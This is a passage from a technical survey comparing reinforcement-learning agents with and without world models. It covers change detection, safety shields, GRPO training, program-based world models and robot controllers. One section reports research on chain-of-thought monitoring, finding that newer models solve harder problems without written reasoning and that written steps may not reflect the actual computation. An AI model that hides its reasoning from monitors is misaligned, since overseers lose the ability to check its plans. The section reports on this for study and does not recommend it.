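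| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless, opening a shortcut | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly, closing a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner needed fewer steps than PPO every time, which supports using the rules to generate experience. Its clearest advantage over DreamerV2 was that it needed less computation. After the key changed, WorldCloner made 1.6 million policy updates, while DreamerV2 made 382 million. WorldCloner's rules used the types, colours and positions of objects, so its advantage doesn't come only from how it stores knowledge.

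An agent can't learn from a change it never encounters, whatever kind of world model it has. DreamerV2 failed to find the shortcut because its old route still worked. It never stepped on the lava, so its world model kept predicting that lava was deadly, and its policy kept avoiding it. The other two agents took more than 25,000 steps to react, and did so only because their behaviour varied a little.

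### Editing one rule by hand

When people know what has changed, they can rewrite the rule themselves so the agent doesn't have to learn it, as with the door in Two Rooms. WorldCloner learned its new rules by itself but took a long time to retrain its policy. Neither study combined the two advantages by letting an agent learn a new rule and then plan directly with it.

To edit a rule in a world model, people can enter the new fact and leave the planner to work out the consequences, but to edit a rule in a policy, they have to work out the consequences themselves. For example, if the left exit now gives 1, changing "always left" to "always right" is correct. If it gives 1.5, the same edit is wrong in cell 1, where left is still best, and correct in the other four cells.

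Editing a readable policy may not be enough to recover from a change. People had to change only one condition in NUDGE's policy for 3Fishes, but they had to retrain the SCoBot in Pong after editing its inputs.

None of these results is a fair comparison of editing and retraining, because the editors already knew what had changed. A fair comparison would also count the editors' time.

### Prediction error as an alarm

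Someone or something has to notice the change before anyone can edit a rule or start retraining. A simple way to detect it is to compare a world model's predictions with what happens.

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used DreamerV3's world model as an alarm. At each step, it predicts the next 15 steps. For each sensor reading x, the system later calculates the average error

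e = (1/15) Σ |predicted x − measured x|

It averages these errors over all the sensors and calculates a similar error for the reward. If either moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the robot starts retraining its world model and policy. It stops once its reward, prediction errors and internal training measures have settled.

The researchers tested this in several ways:

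- They weakened a random joint of a simulated walking figure. It recovered most of its reward within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time.
- They cut the speed of three motors in one leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third. Its walk became stable again after about 5,000 steps on average. In one failed run the measures never settled, and the system gave up.
- They moved a model car from simulation to a real track, where it drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving became stable after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and its reward returned to the simulated level after roughly 40,000.

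They also put socks on the car's rear wheels to make them slip. The reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged sensor error barely changed, even though the error for the car's rate of turning rose sharply. Averaging can hide a large error in one sensor. If 20 sensors each have an error of 0.1 and one rises to 0.5, the average rises only to 0.12. The researchers' earlier paper, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), had found that a change to one part of a simulated arm left the readings from some other parts almost unaffected. An alarm for each sensor would catch more of these changes but would probably raise more false alarms.

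The alarm also has to check the reward error. When the reward at the corridor's left exit drops from 4 to 1, the agent's position still changes exactly as predicted and only the predicted reward is wrong, so an alarm that checked positions alone would miss the drop.

Prediction error can be large even when the rules of the world haven't changed. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two model-based agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a grid world, then measured how well their world models predicted single steps in other rooms without further training. The actions worked the same way in every room.

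The results depended on what the agents observed. When the input was their position on the whole map, their errors rose in new rooms, even in an exact copy of the old room in a different place. The errors stayed much more stable when the input was distances to the nearest obstacles, and agents given both inputs fell in between. An alarm based on map position could therefore go off in a room where everything the robot has learned still applies. Mesbah and Wu chose the distance readings to be less sensitive to a move, so those results are a best case.

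The robot's response to an alarm is a separate decision. Domberg and Schildbach retrain only on data collected after the change, which removes information that is no longer true but also loses old skills. In a LoCA test, this could cause the same forgetting as emptying DreamerV2's memory. Domberg and Schildbach also point out that a damaged inspection robot in a factory may only need to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, whereas a rover on another planet has to keep adapting.

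### Other warning signs

Disagreement within an ensemble can signal an unfamiliar situation before the agent acts, while a prediction error can be measured only afterwards. Plan2Explore, an agent that Meinert and colleagues describe, uses disagreement to find new places to explore, but a designer could also use it to make an agent stop.

Disagreement between networks is a poor sign that consequences have changed in a familiar place. If five networks have learned that the left exit gives a reward of 4, all five will still predict 4 after the reward has dropped. The agent can detect the change only from the reward it receives the next time it takes that exit.

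A contradicted rule gives more specific information than a rise in average error, because an engineer can see which rule failed and in what situation. WorldCloner starts to adapt when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when its predictions keep failing in the same state. But the rule that failed may still be correct. If the perception system mistakes a blue key for a yellow one, the agent will conclude that yellow keys no longer work. Chance can also cause false alarms. If a robot slips on one step in ten, it will slip twice in a row on about one pair of steps in a hundred. Balloch and colleagues tested WorldCloner in deterministic grid worlds, where neither problem arose.

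Model-free agents have fewer signals of a change. One is a drop in reward, and another is the new estimate of an action's value after the agent takes it minus the stored value, which Q-learning already calculates for every update. At the left exit, this difference is suddenly 1 − 4 = −3. It doesn't show whether the reward, the dynamics or the sensor has changed, and it can also be large because the agent hasn't finished learning.

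The PPO agent in the WorldCloner study had no change detector, so Balloch and colleagues left its learning switched on throughout. Alternatively, a designer could give a model-free agent a classifier like the one Alver and colleagues used, because it detects unusual combinations of state and reward without needing predictions of the next state.

### Blocking dangerous actions

An alarm that depends on the outcome of an action may come too late if the action is dangerous. Retraining adds to the risk because an agent usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, as Domberg and Schildbach note. They suggest adding safety rules or a supervising controller.

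One such safeguard is a shield, a program that checks each action against a formal rule before the agent carries it out and replaces any that could break the rule. It works with all three kinds of agent because it doesn't depend on how the agent chose the action.

Suppose builders have replaced the left exit of the corridor with a stairwell, and the floor is wet, so a step may carry a robot either one cell or two. The rule is "never enter the stairwell". The designers also need an abstraction, a simplified model that lists the possible results of each action. They can then construct the shield in three steps:

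1. Block every action that might lead straight into the stairwell. This blocks left in cell 1, and also in cell 2, because the robot might slide two cells.
2. Block every action that might lead to a cell where no allowed action remains.
3. Repeat step 2 until it blocks nothing new.

Here the process ends quickly, because the robot can still go right from both cells. If it tries to go left from cell 2, the shield sends it right instead. The abstraction doesn't have to predict rewards or anything else irrelevant to the rule, so it can be much simpler than a full world model.

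The guarantee depends on the abstraction being accurate. If the designers assumed a dry floor, the shield would block left only in cell 1, and the robot could slide into the stairwell from cell 2. Even with a correct abstraction, the shield can fail if it receives false facts. With the reversed sensor, the robot would read 5 in cell 1, so the shield would allow it to step left and fall.

A shield can also keep blocking an action after the danger is gone. If builders replace the stairwell with a safe exit, the robot can't discover this by trial, because the shield will block the way until someone updates it.

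The robot can detect a change by checking its movements against the abstraction. If it slides three cells when the abstraction allows at most two, the guarantee no longer holds. The robot should then stop, if stopping is safe, until someone has corrected the abstraction.

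## Do the findings carry over to agents built on large pretrained models?

Most of the agents compared so far started with random weights and learned a single game or robot task. Many newer agents start from a large pretrained model, a network already trained to predict text, images or video recorded by others. These agents can also be classified by whether they use a world model, but it is harder to compare how much experience they need because they have learned a great deal before their first reward.

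### Where language-model agents belong

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it works as an agent, its input consists of the instructions, its own earlier text and the results of its earlier actions. Its actions are pieces of text, including commands that run a program or open a web page.

These agents can fall into any cell of the two-by-two table, depending on what people build around the language model:

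| | No world model | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural knowledge | The model learns from reward which text or command to produce | A network predicts the results of several commands, and the agent picks the best |
| Partly symbolic knowledge | The model writes rules for a policy, as in BlendRL | The model writes a program that predicts the environment, and a planner uses it |

A language model's weights determine which word comes next, so an agent built on one may write a sensible rule and then break it, whereas a computer carries out a program exactly as written. This difference weakens the argument that every language-model agent is neuro-symbolic because words name concepts.

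Whether an agent counts as model-free or model-based also depends on its training environment. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, distinguish environments written as code from environments simulated by a neural network. An agent that learns from reward in a coded environment can be model-free, like an agent that plays Atari on an emulator. An agent that trains on a simulated website, where a learned network predicts the page that follows each click, counts as model-based, like DreamerV3.

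### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works well for language models when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a final number with the correct one or running tests on code. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common method in which developers first train the model to imitate long written solutions, then use reinforcement learning with rewards from that program.

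PPO can do the second step, but its value network takes extra memory and computing. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, replaces that network with a comparison between several answers to the same question. As Li and colleagues give it, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, μ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes four answers, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0:

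| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Three | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Four | 0 | – |

If one of the four answers is correct, for instance, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. Training then makes the tokens of that answer more likely and those of the other three less likely, using the same clipping as PPO. A penalty also keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are 0 and the question provides no reward signal.

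This is model-free policy-gradient training. The update uses only the text the model wrote and the reward it received, with no prediction of what a different answer would have led to. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step also reinforces that step. A checker that tests only the final number rewards the intended skill and a successful shortcut equally, as CoinRun did when the coin was always at the end of the level.

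GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. A token in a 100-token answer therefore has ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer. Li and colleagues describe a later method, DAPO, that gives all tokens equal weight and sets separate upper and lower limits for clipping.

### What counts as experience after pretraining?

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof, so every answer in a group would score 0 and the network would learn nothing. Pretraining makes some correct answers likely enough for the model to produce them and be rewarded. Training may then need few rewarded attempts, but that count excludes the text from which the model learned language, arithmetic and programming.

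A pretrained robot controller can adapt to a new robot with far less data than its earlier training used. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduced DreamZero, a controller with 14 billion parameters, in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. They adapted it to a new two-armed robot with 55 recordings, about 30 minutes of data. It had already learned from about 500 hours of recordings of another robot, and its underlying video model had learned from video collected across the web. Thirty minutes is a fair measure of the data operators needed for the new robot, but comparing it with the two hours of play in Atari 100k would be misleading because agents there normally start from nothing.

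Pretraining affects these comparisons much as the hand-written rules in DoorKey do. A language model's training data may already describe keys and doors, or even the game used in the test. Unlike the facts in a set of rules, however, what a pretrained model has learned can't be listed in full.

### Written reasoning as a view of the plan

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These steps look like the plan that researchers had to extract from the Sokoban agent with probes, but anyone can read them without special tools, and an automatic monitor can check them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this monitoring as a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI systems, since it lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

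The steps a model writes may not be the calculation that produces its answer. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 by writing "340 + 68 = 408". If someone changes 340 to 350 and the model continues to 418, the answer depends on the written number. If it still gives 408, it probably found the answer another way. As with probes, intervening gives better evidence of what the model computes than a plausible interpretation does.

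Recent models can do more of this work without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one test, AISI gave models mathematics problems and measured how hard a problem they could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve.

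OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their pretrained version has a lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8, for example, is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's architecture also improve this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without written steps.

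These results show that a short or missing explanation is now weaker evidence that a model did little reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the plan may exist only in its internal activity, as it does in the Sokoban agent. The results don't show that models' usual written reasoning is false, because they concern what models can do when they have to answer without writing any.

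### World models written as programs

A language model can also put its knowledge into a form that a computer can test. In this approach, the agent does the following:

1. It acts for a while and records each state, action, next state and reward.
2. The language model reads some of the records and writes a program that predicts the next state and reward.
3. A computer runs the program on the recorded steps and lists every wrong prediction.
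4. The language model revises the program until it fits the records.
5. A planner uses the program to choose actions, and any new mistake sends the agent back to step 4.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has recorded four steps: left from cells 3, 2 and 1, and right from cell 3. The language model might write:

```
def predict(cell, action):
    if action == "left":
        if cell == 1:
            return "exit", 4
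        return cell - 1, 0
    return cell + 1, 0
```

The program fits all four records and is correct for nine of the ten combinations of cell and action. A table that stored only the agent's experience would cover four. The program is wrong about going right from cell 5, where it predicts a sixth cell instead of an exit with a reward of 2. No test on the existing records can reveal this error. The agent has to try that move, and then the language model can add the missing exit in one line.

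If the agent has never found a reward, a program that predicts a reward of 0 everywhere fits the records perfectly but gives the agent no reason to explore. *WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) therefore adds an optimism condition, which requires that the program also allow the planner to find some route to a reward. If the predicted reward isn't there, the agent still gains a useful counterexample. In grid worlds, WorldCoder needed less interaction than deep reinforcement learning, and it could transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing the code. It also used less computing than agents that consult a language model before every action, since a finished program can be run many times without one.

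Searching one step at a time becomes slow when a plan is long. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing World Models for Bilevel Planning*, gave their agent general actions such as "move to" and had a language model write a detailed world model for each game as a program. The planner first arranges the general actions, then uses the program to find the individual steps. This worked in a range of grid-world games where having the language model write a policy directly did poorly. The comparison supports using the language model to write the world model and a planner to work out the consequences, though people had to supply the general actions.

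One long program is also awkward for a game with many moving objects and some randomness. *PoE-World*, by Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), uses many small programs, each describing one regularity, such as how a ball moves. It combines their predictions by multiplication:

p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

The weights θ are fitted to the recorded data. Suppose one program gives "the ball bounces" a probability of 0.8, with a weight of 1, and another gives it 0.6, with a weight of 0.5. The combined probability is about 0.83. A program with a weight of 0 has no effect, so the agent can discard a bad program without rewriting the others. PoE-World learned from only a few observations and planned in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, including levels it hadn't seen. But, like most rule-based Atari agents, it received lists of objects rather than screen images.

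Lehrach and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied the idea to ten board and card games, four of them newly invented. A language model turned the written rules and some recorded play into a program, and a tree search used the program to choose moves. This agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. The test didn't compare the method with the much stronger models of late 2026. The agent was also told the rules, so its success isn't evidence that it could have discovered them.

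All these programs can be read and edited, like the rules of Concept-Grounded World Models, and a language model does much of the work of writing them. A program can still fit every record for the wrong reason, and it can still calculate correctly from a false list of objects. Experience is also harder to measure, because the language model's pretraining data may include the rules or even the code of Sokoban or Pong.

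### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests agents on unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Agents are scored on how efficiently they use their actions compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%.

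The scores rose quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | Standard | Under 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
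| Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

Poor results from small agents are a bad guide to what pretrained agents can do in a new game. A PPO agent that can't cross an empty road in Freeway has learned only from Freeway, while Astra and Fable have knowledge from many other tasks.

The scores are much weaker evidence about which kind of agent is best. An agent could solve these games by keeping track of the rules in its written reasoning, by writing and testing a program, or by relying on predictions inside the network. These approaches would belong in different cells of the two-by-two table but could all earn the same score. The setup around a model can also make a large difference, as the gap of nearly 30 points between Astra's two results shows. Isolating the effect of an explicit world model would require running the same pretrained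 model with and without one, under the same limits on actions and computing.

### Robots that predict video

Robot control offers more direct comparisons. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and outputs movements. It usually starts from a model pretrained on images and text, then learns to imitate recordings of people operating robots. Because VLAs learn mostly by imitation, their results are more relevant to the value of predicting the world than to reinforcement learning.

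DreamZero predicts a short video of the future along with the movements. Ye and colleagues write this as a product:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video)

where "past" includes the instruction. The network therefore predicts what doing the task will look like and which movements fit that video. This differs from the world models in earlier sections. DreamerV3 can take any action as input and predict its result, while DreamZero predicts the future and the actions together and doesn't compare alternatives.

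Ye and colleagues tested it in places and with objects that were absent from its training. The table gives average progress on the tasks for one type of robot:

| Tasks | DreamZero | Best pretrained VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from training | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Ten new tasks, such as untying shoelaces | 39.5% | 16.3% |

Neither the amount of robot data nor network size explains the gap. The VLAs trained on the same 500 hours of recordings, after thousands of hours from other robots, and a VLA enlarged to about 14 billion parameters made no progress in a smaller test where DreamZero reached 50%. But DreamZero started from a model of video, while the VLAs started from models of still images and text. Its advantage could come from predicting video during robot training, from what the video model had already learned about motion, or from both. The advantage also shrank after extra training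 on particular tasks, leaving DreamZero only about level with the VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with an error in its predicted video, which the robot then followed accurately. The predicted video therefore helps explain a particular move, unlike a rollout from DreamerV3. DreamZero limits the build-up of errors by replacing its predicted frames with real ones after each short burst of movement.

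This approach needs a lot of computing power. A basic version took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Many optimisations cut that to about 0.15 seconds, but on two high-end data-centre chips. Some VLAs run almost three times as often on consumer graphics cards.

### Ranking actions before a robot takes them

*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) adds a world model to a VLA without changing the VLA. At each decision, the VLA proposes five short sequences of movements, and the system adds eight simple ones, such as moving up or closing the gripper. The world model predicts the result of each sequence, a separate model scores the predicted images for progress on the instruction, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score. This is planning in the same sense as TD-MPC2's, with a pretrained policy supplying some of the options.

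The robot had to pick up and place four objects unlike those in the VLA's training, with 20 attempts for each:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| VLA alone | 23.75% |
| World model ranks the VLA's proposals | 42.5% |
| World model ranks the VLA's proposals and the simple movements | 66.25% |
| World model ranks the simple movements only | 0% |
| Random choice from all 13 options | 0% |

This is cleaner evidence for a world model than the DreamZero comparison, because the VLA is identical in the first three rows. Ranking the VLA's proposals nearly doubled its success, so it had often been able to produce a good movement but hadn't selected it. However, the gain comes from the world model and the scoring model together, because ranking requires both.

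The method fails when none of the options is good or when the scoring model ranks the wrong one highest, often because different results look alike from the single camera. It is also slow, taking about 13 seconds for each ranking, although Cui and colleagues expect that evaluating the options in parallel would shorten this a good deal. The system needed no recordings from the new laboratory, but training its world model took two to three days on 384 data-centre chips, or roughly 18,000 to 28,000 chip-hours.

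### Adding reinforcement learning to an imitating robot

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tested what reinforcement learning adds once a VLA has learned by imitation. They first trained two VLAs on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The VLAs then practised in a simulator for reward, while training minimised

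loss = reinforcement learning loss + β × imitation loss on real demonstrations

The second term keeps the policy from drifting towards behaviour that works only in the simulator. On four real tabletop tasks, OpenVLA's average success rose from 40.0% with imitation alone to 64.0%, and π0.5's rose from 45.9% to 66.1%. In a separate pick-and-place test of π0.5, the version with reinforcement learning also lost the least performance when the researchers changed the objects or the robot's starting position.

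People built the simulator and the agents trained in it, so the agents didn't learn a world model or plan with one. OpenVLA, for instance, learned with PPO. Trial and error can therefore improve a pretrained robot policy without a learned world model. Ranking predicted outcomes can also improve such a policy, without training it further. Shi and colleagues evaluated only one trained copy of each policy, so the results don't show how much the gain would vary across training runs.
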